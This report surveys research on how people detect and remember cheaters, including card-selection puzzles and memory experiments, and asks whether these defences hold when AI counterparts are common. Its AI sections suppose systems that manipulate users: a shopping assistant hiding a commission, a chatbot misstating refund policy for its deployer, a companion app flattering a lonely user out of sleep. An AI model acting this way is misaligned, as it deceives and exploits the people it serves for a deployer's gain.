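# Human defences against cheaters and whether they hold when AI counterparts are common

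## Cheating, trust and what it means for a defence to depend on rarity

Human defences against cheaters are the habits of mind and social practices that protect people from exploitation by others. People notice when someone takes a benefit without giving what they owe in return, and they remember who did it. They also judge whether a speaker is honest and warn each other through gossip. These defences developed among humans, in communities where most dealings were probably honest enough to be worthwhile. When a person converses or bargains with an AI system, the other party is no longer human, but this does not necessarily change how often the other party cheats.

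In *Social Exchange*, Cosmides and Tooby (2005) define a cheater as someone who intentionally takes the benefit of an exchange without meeting the requirement attached to it. Someone who forgets to return a favour has made a mistake, and detecting mistakes would do little to help a system for finding cheaters, because mistakes do not predict what the person will do next time. In this report, a manipulator is a party that steers another's beliefs or choices by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, for its own ends or someone else's. An AI counterpart is an AI system that a person deals with as a party to a conversation or exchange, whether or not the person knows it is an AI. Its deployer is the person or organisation that runs it for their own purposes.

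### Why exchange invites cheating

In a social exchange, such as trade, food sharing or returning favours, each side provides a benefit on condition that the other does something in return. Cosmides and Tooby point out that every documented human culture has social exchange, while researchers have reported it in only a handful of other species, including chimpanzees and vampire bats (and some of those reports are disputed). This rarity is surprising because social exchange leaves both sides better off.

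The Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game in economics and biology, illustrates the difficulty. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat, without knowing the other's choice. In each cell, the first number is the first player's payoff and the second is the second player's.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

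The first player does better by cheating whatever the second player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a cheat. The second player faces the same choice, so if both follow their own interest, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 by cooperating.

The same thing happens in a whole population. Let *p* be the share of people who always cooperate, let everyone else always cheat, and let partners meet at random for a single game. A cooperator then earns 3*p* on average and a cheat earns 1 + 4*p*, so the cheat is always ahead, by 1 + *p*. Yet the population's average payoff is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which rises from 1 when everyone cheats to 3 when everyone cooperates. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes this as the general predicament, in which defectors out-earn cooperators in any mixed population and a population of only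 defectors does worst of all.

Kinship partly explains why people help each other, since helping relatives favours copies of the helper's own genes. Help between unrelated people needs another explanation, and in 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed one. He imagined a drowning man who has a one-in-two chance of dying if nobody helps, and a stranger who could attempt a rescue with a one-in-twenty risk that both will die. If their positions are later reversed and the rescued man returns the favour, each faces a total risk of about one in ten instead of one in two. But a man who accepts rescue and later refuses to help does better still, because his risk is only one in twenty.

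Trivers answered that cheating must later hurt the cheat. The cheat loses overall if the rescuer withholds all future help and that help would have been worth more than the effort saved by cheating. This requires the rescuer to know who cheated and be willing to refuse them. Trivers also distinguished gross cheating, where the cheat gives nothing back, from subtle cheating, where the cheat always gives back a little less than was due. Subtle cheating is harder to detect and less clearly worth punishing, because a slightly unfair partner can still be better than none.

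Cosmides and Tooby argue that cooperation cannot be evolutionarily stable without reliable detection of cheaters. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rival strategy can displace it once it is established. People who help unconditionally benefit every non-reciprocator they meet and get nothing in return, so non-reciprocators spread until the helpers are gone. Helpers who continue only with those who reciprocate can resist being displaced.

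They add that conditional helpers can also invade a population of cheats. That claim needs a qualification, which follows from the numbers in the table. Suppose each pair plays *n* rounds. Some people always cheat, and the rest play tit for tat, which means they cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's last move.

- Two tit-for-tat players earn 3*n* each.
- A cheat who meets a tit-for-tat player earns 5 once and then 1 per round, which makes *n* + 4, and the victim earns *n* − 1.
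- Two cheats earn *n* each.

When people meet at random, tit for tat does better than cheating if its share of the population is greater than 1/(2*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of rounds. For ten rounds the threshold is one in seventeen, so tit for tat does better even when about 94% of people cheat. For three rounds its share must be more than a third, and for two rounds it has no advantage at any share.

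So a defence as simple as refusing to be fooled twice works even when a great many people cheat, as long as relationships are long. If they are short, it works only when almost nobody cheats. The calculation assumes that people never confuse one partner with another or misread what a partner did, but real people do both.

### Base rates and frequency dependence

The base rate is the share of encounters, messages or partners that are of a given kind, such as the share of messages that are dishonest. It affects what a defence achieves even when the defence stays the same. For example, a reader might receive 1,000 messages, flag 90% of the dishonest ones and wrongly flag 10% of the honest ones.

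| Dishonest messages in the 1,000 | Messages flagged | Share of flagged messages that are dishonest | Share of accepted messages that are dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 116 | 16% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 500 | 90% | 10% |
| 900 | 820 | 99% | 50% |

When lies are rare, most accusations are false, but nearly everything the reader believes is true. When lies are common, almost all the accusations are correct, but half of what the reader believes is a lie. These results differ even though everyone's skill is the same in each row, so a single accuracy figure from an experiment is a poor guide to life outside it unless the base rates match.

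The other idea concerns how the number of cheats changes over time. In the usual biological sense, given in LibreTexts' textbook page *Frequency Dependent Selection*, positive frequency-dependent selection favours common types and negative frequency-dependent selection favours rare ones. The terms can also be applied to behaviour. As a strategy becomes more common, it shows negative frequency dependence if it benefits its users less, and positive frequency dependence if it benefits them more or spreads faster.

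Cheating in the one-off game is negatively frequency-dependent in this loose sense, since a lone cheat among cooperators earns 5 and a cheat among cheats earns 1. Cheats still take over, because their lead over cooperators shrinks as they spread but never becomes a deficit. *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding* (Brisson, 2018) uses a stricter definition, which the cheats in the table don't meet: rare variants must have an advantage specifically because they are rare, and common ones must suffer because they are common. For cheats to remain a stable minority, something has to make cheating worse than honesty once enough people do it, and researchers have built population models to find out what that might be.

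Tit for tat is a case of positive frequency dependence. In the ten-round game, it wins only when more than one in seventeen players use it, and as it wins it spreads, which gives it more partners to cooperate with. Cheating can also lead to more cheating, if people who meet a lot of it conclude that honesty is foolish and stop cooperating.

### Three ways rarity can matter

The claim that a defence depends on rarity could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

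The defence may become less accurate when cheats are common. Someone who habitually believes what they hear is right 98% of the time when 2% of statements are false, but only half the time when half are false. Memory for cheats might also get worse if it depends on cheats standing out, because they would no longer stand out once they were common. But frequent exposure could have the opposite effect by giving people practice. An experiment can measure whether accuracy falls by changing the proportion of cheats and keeping everything else the same.

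The defence may also stay accurate but take too many resources to use on everyone. Suppose that a person gains 3 from an honest deal, loses 5 to a cheat, and can use up 1 to check a partner perfectly and walk away from a bad one. When fewer than one partner in five is a cheat, it is better to trust everybody, because the checks use up more than they save. (Biologists have worked out a similar crossing point, the acceptance threshold, for birds that may have a cuckoo's egg in the nest.) Above one in five, checking is better, but finding each honest partner takes more checks as cheats become more common, about one when cheats are 2% of the population, two when they are half and ten when they are 90%. Above two-thirds, the checks use up more than the honest deals bring in, so a sensible person stops dealing with strangers even though the check still works perfectly.

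People usually keep this bill down by checking only when something looks wrong. That works well while few things look wrong.

The remaining possibility is that a defence works only because failed cheats leave the population. They may lose their partners, go broke, die, or give up and turn honest. Suppose a population starts with 50 honest people and 50 cheats, and the honest people catch nine cheats in ten each season. If those caught have to leave, cheats are 9% of the population after one season and about 1% after two. If every cheat who is caught instead comes back under a new name, cheats are still half of the population after a hundred seasons, even though detection is equally good. In this case the defence itself makes cheats rare, but only if failure has consequences for them.

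This last dependence is the easiest to miss, I suspect because a test of individual skill cannot reveal it. An experiment can show that people spot a cheat nine times in ten without showing what happens to the cheat afterwards.

### Common AI and common manipulative AI

People already deal with AI counterparts often, and from an early age. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Daily use ranged from about 20% in the United States, Britain and Canada to almost 40% in Brazil. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes survey data on younger American children from the non-profit Common Sense Media. Nearly half of those aged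 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or AI companion, and nearly three-quarters have used a chatbot by the age of 13. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT and Claude.

These surveys count people who have used AI, not the share of their dealings that are with an AI. Respondents also can't report dealings they didn't know were with an AI, such as an argument with an undisclosed bot. The surveys don't measure how many of the systems were manipulative.

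That last quantity has to be kept separate from the rest. Suppose 80% of a person's dealings are with AI counterparts and 2% of those counterparts manipulate. Manipulative AI then accounts for 0.80 × 0.02, or 1.6%, of all dealings. If only 10% of dealings are with AI but 40% of those systems manipulate, the figure is 4%, which is two and a half times as high even though AI's share of dealings is an eighth as large.

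Dealings with people count as well. If 5% of them involve a manipulator, that is the base rate for someone who deals only with people. In the 80% case, manipulation through AI makes up 1.6% of all dealings and manipulation by people makes up 1%. The total is 2.6%, roughly half the rate without AI. These numbers are invented, and others could give the opposite result, but they show why "most counterparts are AI" does not imply "most counterparts are out to deceive". A defence that fails only when manipulators are common could therefore still work when most counterparts are AI.

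An average of 1.6% can mislead because AI counterparts may not behave independently. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, note that most models of mixed human and AI populations treat artificial agents as independent, but real ones may belong to particular companies or act for interest groups, and may coordinate. A deployer running a million conversations could, in principle, change the conduct of all of them in an afternoon, whereas human manipulators have to be recruited one at a time. A low base rate this month is therefore weaker evidence that the rate will be low next month than it would be in a human population.

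A small share of AI agents can also affect a group, for better or worse. Han and colleagues describe experiments in which a few bots making random moves helped people on a network coordinate, and others in which agents that always cooperated sustained cooperation among people who might otherwise have defected. In some models, a small fraction of unconditional cooperators is enough to stabilise cooperation.

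This only appears to contradict Cosmides and Tooby, who argue that cheats exploit unconditional helpers. The bots in these models are hard-coded to keep helping however badly they do, so losses never drive them out. Their number depends on whoever deploys them. The same would hold for a manipulative bot with a patient deployer. Even if people saw through it every time, that alone would not make it rarer.

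## The card-selection experiments on detecting cheaters

People must notice cheating before they can refuse to deal with a cheat. Psychologists have mostly used a four-card puzzle to study how people notice it. Peter Wason devised the puzzle in 1966 to test whether people reason logically.

### How the puzzle works

Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, describe the standard version of the selection task. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, B, 2 and 5. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 2 on the other. Subjects say which cards they would need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four cards.

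The correct cards are A and 5. Only an A paired with a number other than 2 can break the rule, so the A needs checking for its number and the 5 for an A on its other side. The B doesn't need checking because the rule applies only to As. The 2 doesn't need checking either, because any letter can go with a 2. More than 80% of people fail this version, usually by picking A and 2, or A alone.

Everyday content doesn't help by itself. Cosmides and Tooby (2015), in *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange*, report that only 26% of 111 students solved a version about a disease and its symptom. But 76% of subjects solved a version in which each card stood for a teenager who could borrow their parents' car only if they filled the tank.

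| Card | Place in the rule | Place in the exchange | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed the car | "If" part true | Took the benefit | Yes, the tank may be empty |
| Did not borrow the car | "If" part false | Took no benefit | No |
| Filled the tank | "Then" part true | Met the requirement | No |
| Did not fill the tank | "Then" part false | Did not meet the requirement | Yes, they may have borrowed the car |

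The logic is the same as in the letter puzzle. A rule like this one, which lets someone take a benefit only if they meet a requirement, is called a social contract. Across studies, 65–80% of people solve puzzles about social contracts, compared with 5–30% for puzzles about rules that describe how things are.

### Looking for cheats instead of logical errors

In *The logic of social exchange*, Cosmides (1989) explained this gap with social contract theory. According to the theory, natural selection has given people mental procedures specialised for reasoning about exchange, including one for finding anyone who may have taken a benefit without meeting its requirement.

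People might do well on familiar rules simply because they have practised them, so Cosmides used rules that none of her subjects could have met before, such as one that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattooed face. Some subjects read a story that made this rule a social contract, in which the men of a tribe prize cassava root as an aphrodisiac but only those with a tattoo may eat it. Others read a story in which the same rule merely described a state of affairs. In these experiments, more than 70% of subjects solved the social contracts, compared with fewer than 25% for the matching descriptions.

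These results could still mean that exchange simply helps people think logically. To test this, Cosmides switched the order of the rule, so that it became the offer "If you tattoo your face, I will give you cassava root." In formal logic, only a man who gets the tattoo and receives no root breaks this rule, so the correct cards are the tattooed man and the man who got no root. Someone looking for cheats needs the other two cards, the man who got the root and the man with no tattoo. About 70% of subjects chose this second pair, even though it is logically wrong. Almost nobody chose it when the switched rule was only a description.

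What counts as cheating also depends on whose side a person is on. In an experiment by Gigerenzer and Hug that Cosmides and Tooby describe, the rule was that an employee must have worked for a firm for over ten years to get a pension. All subjects read the same rule, but employers and employees stood to lose different things. Subjects in the role of employer checked the people with pensions and those with short service. Subjects in the role of employee checked the people with long service and those without pensions.

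Children as young as three can spot someone breaking a rule. When a mother in a story told her daughter Carol to wear an apron if she rode her bicycle, British three-year-olds picked out the picture of Carol being naughty 72–83% of the time. When a rule only described something, three- and four-year-olds found the violation 40% of the time.

### Intent, benefit and opportunity

Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, removed the elements of cheating from the card-selection puzzles one at a time. Every rule had the same logical form, and each subject solved only one puzzle.

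| Rule | What varied | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wear a red rock round the ankle | when going out at night | 80% |
| | when staying home at night | 52% |
| | when taking out the garbage | 44% |
| Follow a department store's paperwork rule | a manager must approve sales over $30 | 72% |
| | a manager must sign blue inventory forms | 48% |
| | blue inventory forms must go in the metal bin | 32% |
| Give places at a good school only to local children | mothers handle their own children's papers | 68% |
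| | angry volunteers want to embarrass their boss | 45% |
| | absent-minded volunteers may slip up | 27% |

Some of the rock rules and store rules involve a benefit, and others don't. Students like going out at night, so a rule about going out restricts something they want, while a rule about garbage doesn't. A store asks managers to approve large sales because customers might not pay, but it is hard to see what anyone would gain from a blue form. The school puzzles kept the same rule and changed the suspects. The mothers meant to break the rule and stood to gain from it. The angry volunteers also meant to break it but would not get a school place by doing so, and the absent-minded volunteers had neither the intention nor the benefit.

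These groups were small, with 25 to 34 people each, and some of the differences are only weakly supported. The drop from 72% to 48% in the store is significant only on a one-sided test. A larger experiment, with about 350 people, provides stronger evidence. It used only the school rule and independently varied three things: whether the volunteers meant to break the rule, whether they had a child who would benefit, and whether breaking it was easy. In the version where breaking the rule was hard, the children's names were replaced with code numbers, so the volunteers could not tell whose papers they were handling. The success rate was 64% when all three conditions were present, 46% with any two, and 26% with one or none.

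People look much less carefully for violations that seem accidental, even when the violator gains from them. When a mother might have won a place for her child through an innocent mistake, and the papers carried names, only 41% of subjects chose the right cards. This fits Cosmides and colleagues' definition of a cheater, which excludes honest mistakes, but it also gives cheaters a reason to make their violations look like mistakes. Cosmides and Tooby acknowledge that people can do this. They expect suspicion to grow when someone makes too many mistakes or profits greatly from a single one, but as of 2015 they knew of no test of this prediction.

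Subjects who read about the code numbers knew that the volunteers still wanted to cheat and still had something to gain, yet only 46% chose the right cards. A visible safeguard was enough to make subjects search less carefully for cheaters, although nobody had shown that the safeguard worked.

### The Shiwiar and a patient with brain damage

If skill at detecting cheaters is part of human nature, people who live very differently from American students should have it too. In *Cross-cultural evidence of cognitive adaptations for social exchange among the Shiwiar*, Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides (2002) tested 21 people in a remote part of the Ecuadorian Amazon who live by hunting, fishing, gardening and foraging. Since the subjects did not read, the researchers replaced the writing with photographs behind small paper doors and played the instructions from a tape. In one puzzle, a man could eat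 an aphrodisiac nut only if he had a tattoo on his chest. In another, a man offered the use of his motorboat to anyone who gave him a basket of fish.

The Shiwiar chose the cards that could expose a cheater 81–86% of the time, compared with 75–92% for Harvard students on similar puzzles. The Shiwiar chose each irrelevant card 29–48% of the time, so they weren't just choosing every card.

But the match with Harvard depends on how the answers are scored. Most experiments count an answer as correct only if it includes both of the right cards and no others. By that standard, 33.3% of the Shiwiar solved the tattoo puzzle and 47.6% the motorboat puzzle, well below the usual 65–80%. On a descriptive rule about butterflies and flowers, 14.3% answered correctly. Sugiyama and colleagues attribute the extra choices to curiosity and to unfamiliarity with tests, which require people to ignore interesting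 information. This is plausible because several of the extra cards could have revealed someone being generous. The gap between the tattoo puzzle and the descriptive rule just missed statistical significance, but they calculated that a study of this size had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect that large. They could not add subjects because they had already tested everyone in the village who was willing.

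A different kind of evidence comes from R.M., a man who injured his brain in a bicycle accident at 25. The accident damaged his orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, and cut off much of the input to both amygdalae, which help to process emotion. In *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange* (2002), Stone, Cosmides and colleagues gave him puzzles about social contracts and about precautions, such as wearing a safety mask when working with toxic chemicals. Most people do equally well on both types.

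| | Social contracts | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| R.M. | 38.9% | 70% |
| Patient R.B. | 83% | 85% |
| Patient B.G. | 100% | 100% |
| Average of 37 people without brain damage | 69.8% | 71% |

R.B. and B.G. had extensive damage to overlapping areas, and R.B. had lost more tissue than R.M. Brain damage in general therefore doesn't explain R.M.'s scores. Difficulty doesn't explain them either, because the puzzles he failed were not the ones other people found hard. His family said he did not notice when people took advantage of him.

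A single patient can show that two abilities are separable, but not what the damaged part was for. Stone and colleagues say that a patient with the opposite pattern, poor on precautions and good on social contracts, would strengthen the case. R.M. also had trouble working out what other people think and feel. Because intentions matter so much in the school puzzles, he may have lost some of the general ability to infer mental states that cheater detection draws on, rather than a procedure used only for catching cheats.

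### Rival explanations

In 1985, Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn from everyday life a general pattern for permission, in which anyone who wants to do one thing must first do another. They called such patterns pragmatic reasoning schemas. On their account, people catch cheats because cheats break permission rules. The rock, store and school puzzles count heavily against this, because all of them involve a permission rule and people did badly on most of them.

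Lloyd (1999), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, had objected that the earlier experiments did not decide between Cosmides's theory and Cheng and Holyoak's. Lloyd, a philosopher of science, argued that Cosmides had stretched the idea of a cost to cover any requirement. For example, people may give blood only if they are HIV-negative, but being HIV-negative is not a cost to them. Without costs, the two theories differed only over whether the permitted action had to be a benefit, and Cheng and Holyoak could adjust theirs to fit. Lloyd concluded that Cosmides's case relied on an appeal to evolution to make up for what the data could not show.

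The 2010 experiments answer part of this. Changing two words in the rock rule, which also changed the benefit, lowered performance by 28 percentage points. In a side experiment, whether the requirement was burdensome or pleasant made no difference, so Lloyd was right that it need not be a burden. Cosmides and colleagues reply that people impose requirements to get something they want, whether or not it burdens the other side.

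The origin of the skill is harder to settle. Lloyd suggested finding out which experiences build a schema, then checking whether the schema varies across cultures with those experiences. The Shiwiar study comes close to that test, and its results support Cosmides. But Shiwiar children grow up with favours and obligations too, so they could have learned the skill from experiences common to all societies.

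Several other psychologists have suggested that people choose cards according to what they stand to gain or lose from what they find. Cosmides and colleagues point out that in the large school experiment, the town lost the same amount whenever an outsider got a place, but success fell from 64% to 26% as intent and opportunity were removed. People also spot accidental breaches of safety rules as readily as deliberate ones, so they don't ignore accidents in general. This answers accounts that include only the immediate loss. But someone who thinks about future dealings has more to gain from exposing a habitual cheat than someone who makes honest mistakes, and less reason to search where cheating is hard. A utility account that included future dealings would therefore predict much the same results as social contract theory, although it would still have to explain R.M.'s results.

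Sperber and Girotto doubt that the puzzle measures reasoning. In their view, people pick the cards that seem relevant once they have understood the story, and then stop. As evidence, they describe a puzzle in which a prince boasts that everyone of working age in his country has a job. The boast describes the country and involves no exchange, but 70% of subjects chose the correct cards. The story had made them think of the unemployed, who would prove the prince wrong. When the prince said instead that everyone over 65 was without a job, only 25% chose correctly.

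Performance on a permission rule could collapse too. The rule required travellers to East Africa to have a cholera vaccination. When subjects believed it was in force, 62% chose the cards that could reveal a violation. When they learned that it had lapsed and had to check whether misinformed travellers had obeyed it anyway, only 15% did.

Cosmides and Tooby had already replied, in a paper with Laurence Fiddick in 2000, that a specialised mental system should override a more general one when both could handle the same problem. The school experiment gave them a more direct answer, because the rule stayed the same while performance changed. They add that a violation should be most relevant when someone cheats despite safeguards, yet the code numbers made people do worse. That argument is weaker than it looks, because Sperber and Girotto never said that relevance depends on the rule alone, and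 a reader told about the code numbers might reasonably conclude that there was nothing to find. The prince's boast does show that a high score alone does not establish a specialised mechanism. The switched rules and the changes of suspect are better evidence, because people's choices there followed the definition of a cheat in detail.

Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys (2013), in *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, tested whether detecting cheaters takes mental effort. In their main experiment, 281 Belgian students attempted either a social contract puzzle or a descriptive one, and some had to remember a pattern of four dots at the same time. Remembering the dots made people worse at the descriptive puzzle but had no detectable effect on the social contract puzzle. In a study of 191 teenagers, the older ones did better than the younger ones only on the descriptive puzzle.

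In a third study, of 117 students, scores on a short test of reflective thinking correlated with success on the descriptive puzzle (0.38) but not significantly with success on the social contract (0.16). This is weak evidence of a real difference, because with about 55 people in each group, a gap of that size between two correlations could easily arise by chance. The dot experiment is stronger, but it does not show whether Cosmides or Sperber is right. The dots appeared after the students had read the story, which, on Sperber and Girotto's account, may already have made the possible cheats stand out.

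### Whether the skill depends on cheats being rare

None of these experiments varied the share of cheaters. In the usual version, subjects never turn the cards over, so they don't learn whether anyone cheated. The closest they came was the story with the code numbers, which made cheating seem less likely and led people to search less. If the reverse is also true, people should search harder where cheating seems common, and their accuracy would stay the same or improve as cheaters became more common.

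Other results also suggest that the skill needs no particular level of exposure. People do as well on social contracts they have never encountered as on those they have known all their lives. Harvard students, who live in a market economy full of strangers, and the Shiwiar, who do not, chose the cheat-revealing cards about equally often. *Validity of an Instrument to Detect Cheating* (2021), however, cites literature suggesting that people in corrupt societies become so used to cheating that they stop noticing it. If so, they might never think to look for cheating in ordinary life, yet still solve the puzzle perfectly. The card experiments cannot detect that failure, because the instructions tell subjects to look for violations.

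The dot experiment suggests that deciding whom to check takes few mental resources. The checking itself takes no effort in the experiments, but parents who lend out a car have to go and read the fuel gauge each time. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on how often the tank comes back empty.

Nobody in the card-selection experiments loses a partner or a reputation, so the experiments cannot show whether catching cheaters makes them less common. That depends partly on whether people remember who cheated, which separate experiments would have to test.

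### When the terms are hidden

Subjects in the puzzle know the rule and what each party wants, and the cards are always accurate. The puzzle therefore measures whether people recognise a violation when the facts are available, which is a separate skill from spotting a liar.

None of these experiments involved an AI counterpart, so we can only infer what they imply about AI. In many dealings with AI, people would not know the rule they needed to check. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends a kettle and its deployer earns a commission on the sale. A customer who doesn't know about the commission has no reason to see an exchange, because the advice looks free and the recommendation looks routine. The blue inventory form in the store puzzle also looked routine, and success fell to 48% and then 32% as the signs of a benefit disappeared.

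The other two ingredients could also be missing. If a chatbot misstates a refund policy in its deployer's favour, the customer will probably take it for a malfunction, and people search poorly for violations that look accidental. A badge for passing a safety audit might make people less watchful, as the code numbers did, even if the auditors never looked at commissions.

A manipulator may not need to break any agreement. A companion app that flatters a lonely user into staying up until three in the morning deprives him of sleep without breaking any agreement with him. Even a perfect ability to detect broken social contracts would not protect him from this kind of manipulation.

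If this inference is right, an assistant with a concealed commission would escape the check no matter how many AI systems are manipulative. Disclosure might help if it includes who gains and how. Once subjects in the school puzzles knew that a woman was the child's mother, they needed little prompting to see why she might favour her own child.

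## Experiments on remembering who cheated

Catching a cheater does little good if the person forgets it by the next meeting. In 1996, psychologists reported that people remember cheaters especially well. Others could not reproduce the result, and researchers began to ask whether the effect appears only when cheaters are uncommon.

### A result that did not replicate

In *Enhanced memory for faces of cheaters*, Mealey, Daood and Krage (1996) asked students to rate the attractiveness of men in photographs. Each photograph came with a sentence that gave the man's social status and described something he had done that was dishonest, trustworthy or neither. A week later, the students saw the same photographs without the sentences, mixed with an equal number of new ones, and said which they remembered. They recognised the cheaters most often. Mealey and colleagues concluded that people have evolved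 highly selective ways of attending to and storing social information.

The differences were small. Of 12 faces of each kind, the students recognised an average of 5.7 cheaters, 5.54 men with an irrelevant description and 5.12 trustworthy men. Mehl and Buchner, in *No enhanced memory for faces of cheaters*, point out that the gap between the irrelevant and the trustworthy men, which the theory had not predicted, was larger than the gap between the cheaters and the irrelevant men. The order was reversed for men in high-status jobs.

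Mehl and Buchner then ran three experiments of their own, with 283 people in total and descriptions matched for length and status. Participants rated the cheaters as much less attractive, so they had clearly taken in the descriptions. But they recognised the cheaters no better than the other people described, whether they were tested a week later or immediately. Barclay and Lalumière's *Do people differentially remember cheaters?* (2006) had already found no such effect with 164 students and 40 faces.

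### Recognising a face and remembering what its owner did

Mehl and Buchner also object that recognising a face is no protection by itself. Someone who remembers meeting a man, but not whether he stole a wallet or returned one, can't tell whether to lend him money. Psychologists use the term "source memory" for memory of the circumstances of an encounter.

Measuring it means separating memory from guesswork. In the usual test, people see a face, say whether it is old or new and, if they say old, whether its owner cheated or cooperated. Suppose a person recognises a cheater's face with probability *D* and then remembers the cheating with probability *d*. When they don't remember the conduct, they guess "cheater" with probability *g*. When they don't recognise the face at all, they guess that it is old with probability *b*. Their chance of labelling a cheater correctly is then

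*D* × *d* + *D* × (1 − *d*) × *g* + (1 − *D*) × *b* × *g*.

Only the first term involves remembering the cheating. A person who recognises every face but remembers nobody's conduct, and guesses that they all cheated, will label every cheater correctly but will also label every cooperator as a cheater. Researchers can estimate *d* separately from the guesses by comparing the answers for cheaters, cooperators and new faces.

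On this measure, people did remember cheaters better in several experiments. Bell and Buchner (2009), in *Enhanced Source Memory for Names of Cheaters*, found this advantage even when people saw only names. The same laboratory had already reported it for faces, but a 2025 retest fell short of significance (p = 0.095), according to FORRT's *No enhanced recognition memory, but better source memory for faces of cheaters*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Bell, Buchner and colleagues (2012), in *How Specific Is Source Memory for Faces of Cheaters?*, found that people may remember that someone was bad without remembering the details.

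### When most partners cheat

In 2008, Barclay varied the share of cheaters to test whether people still remember them when they are common. As Volstorf, Rieskamp and Stevens explain in *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare* (2011), Barclay told people how each partner would behave in a later game of trust, then tested their memory within minutes. People remembered whichever type of partner was rare.

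Volstorf and colleagues instead had people learn from experience. In Berlin, 126 adults played the Prisoner's Dilemma for money with 20 partners that they knew were computer programs. Each partner had a first name and a photograph of a human face. Depending on the group, 20%, 50% or 80% of the partners always defected, and the rest played tit for tat. Participants met each partner ten times and didn't know that a memory test would follow. About ten minutes after the last game, and again a week later, they had to pick out their old partners, who were mixed in with 20 new faces, and label each partner a cooperator or a defector.

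Volstorf and colleagues excluded 27 people who had cooperated with the tit-for-tat partners at most 13% of the time. Those partners copied how they were treated, so they looked much like defectors to these people. The remaining 99 people recognised 99.1% of the faces they had seen before after ten minutes and 98.3% after a week. Their scores for remembering how partners had behaved, corrected for guessing, seemed to fit the rarity effect very well.

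| Defectors among the 20 partners | Type with the higher score | Participants with this pattern after 10 minutes | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Defectors | 89% | 92% |
| 10 | Neither | 84% | 77% |
| 16 | Cooperators | 93% | 93% |

The average differences were large by the usual standards, with effect sizes of 0.80 in both unequal groups after ten minutes, and 0.75 and 0.80 after a week. Volstorf and colleagues concluded that people remember whichever type is rare, rather than cheaters in particular.

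The correction produces this pattern almost by itself. Volstorf and colleagues took the percentage of defectors that a person labelled correctly and subtracted the percentage of all recognised partners whom that person called defectors. They did the same for cooperators. Someone in the first group who labels 80% of each type correctly calls 32% of the partners defectors and 68% cooperators. The corrected scores are then 48 for defectors and 12 for cooperators, even though the person remembers both types equally well. Someone who labels only 50% of defectors but 90% of cooperators correctly scores 32 for defectors and 8 for cooperators, the same four-to-one ratio.

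If *q* is the share of defectors and people recognise every old face and no new ones, the two scores have the ratio (1 − *q*) to *q* for anyone who does better than chance. The ratio is therefore four to one, one to one and one to four in the three groups. Recognition was nearly perfect in this experiment, so the scores can't show which type people remembered better. The one-to-one ratio also explains why so many people in the middle group had no preference.

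The better evidence for a rarity effect comes from Bell, Buchner and Musch. According to Volstorf and colleagues, the three found it in their own trust game and in a reanalysis of Barclay's data, where they used a model like the one above to separate memory from guessing. Both memory tests came within minutes, so we don't yet know whether the effect lasts a week.

### Remembering the shorter list

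The rarity effect, if it is real, means that people forget cheaters when cheaters are common. Volstorf and colleagues argue that this is a sensible way to save effort. Someone with 20 partners, 16 of whom cheat, can memorise the four cooperators and assume that everybody else cheats.

Forgetting a name also does less harm when the list is of cooperators rather than cheats. Suppose an honest deal is worth 3, being cheated loses 5, and people forget one name in ten from whichever list they keep. Those who forget a cheat will trust that person and lose 5, while those who forget a cooperator will avoid that person and miss a deal worth 3.

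| Cheats among 20 partners | Expected loss from a list of cheats | Expected loss from a list of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 8.0 | 1.2 |

With these numbers, keeping a list of cooperators works better than keeping a list of cheats once cheats are more than three-eighths of the partners. A person who switches to it will remember individual cheats less well but be better protected. A list of cooperators also works against a cheat who comes back under a new name, although it excludes honest strangers too.

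The difficulty is finding the cooperators. Of the 27 people whom Volstorf and colleagues excluded, 23 came from the 84 who faced 50% or 80% defectors, and four from the 42 who faced 20%. The excluded people had almost stopped cooperating, so they had little chance to discover who would have cooperated in return. The remaining participants also cooperated with cooperators less often when cooperators were rare (48.5% of the time) than when they were common (58.0%).

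### Surprise, or a special memory for cheaters?

Bell, Buchner and their colleagues explain these results by expectancy violation, meaning that people better remember behaviour that surprises them. *Separating conditional and unconditional cooperation in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Bell, Mieth and Buchner, 2017) summarises experiments in which people remembered cheating better than cooperation when the partner looked trustworthy, and the reverse when the partner looked untrustworthy.

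Mieth, Schaper and colleagues (2020), in *Memory and metamemory for social interactions*, had 185 people play for money with 40 partners, half of whom looked trustworthy. Half of each kind cheated. People who simply played the game had slightly better source memory for partners whose behaviour didn't match their looks. When they couldn't remember, they guessed from appearances, choosing "cheater" for 71% of the untrustworthy-looking faces and 38% of the trustworthy-looking ones.

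Other participants had to predict, after each round, how well they would remember the partner's conduct. Their predictions were backwards, as they expected to remember a shifty-looking cheat better than an honest-looking one. Making the predictions also seems to have changed what they remembered, because this group did not remember surprising behaviour significantly better. In a separate survey of 100 students, people believed that cheating is more memorable than cooperation. People who are sure they will remember a cheat may not bother to write down the name.

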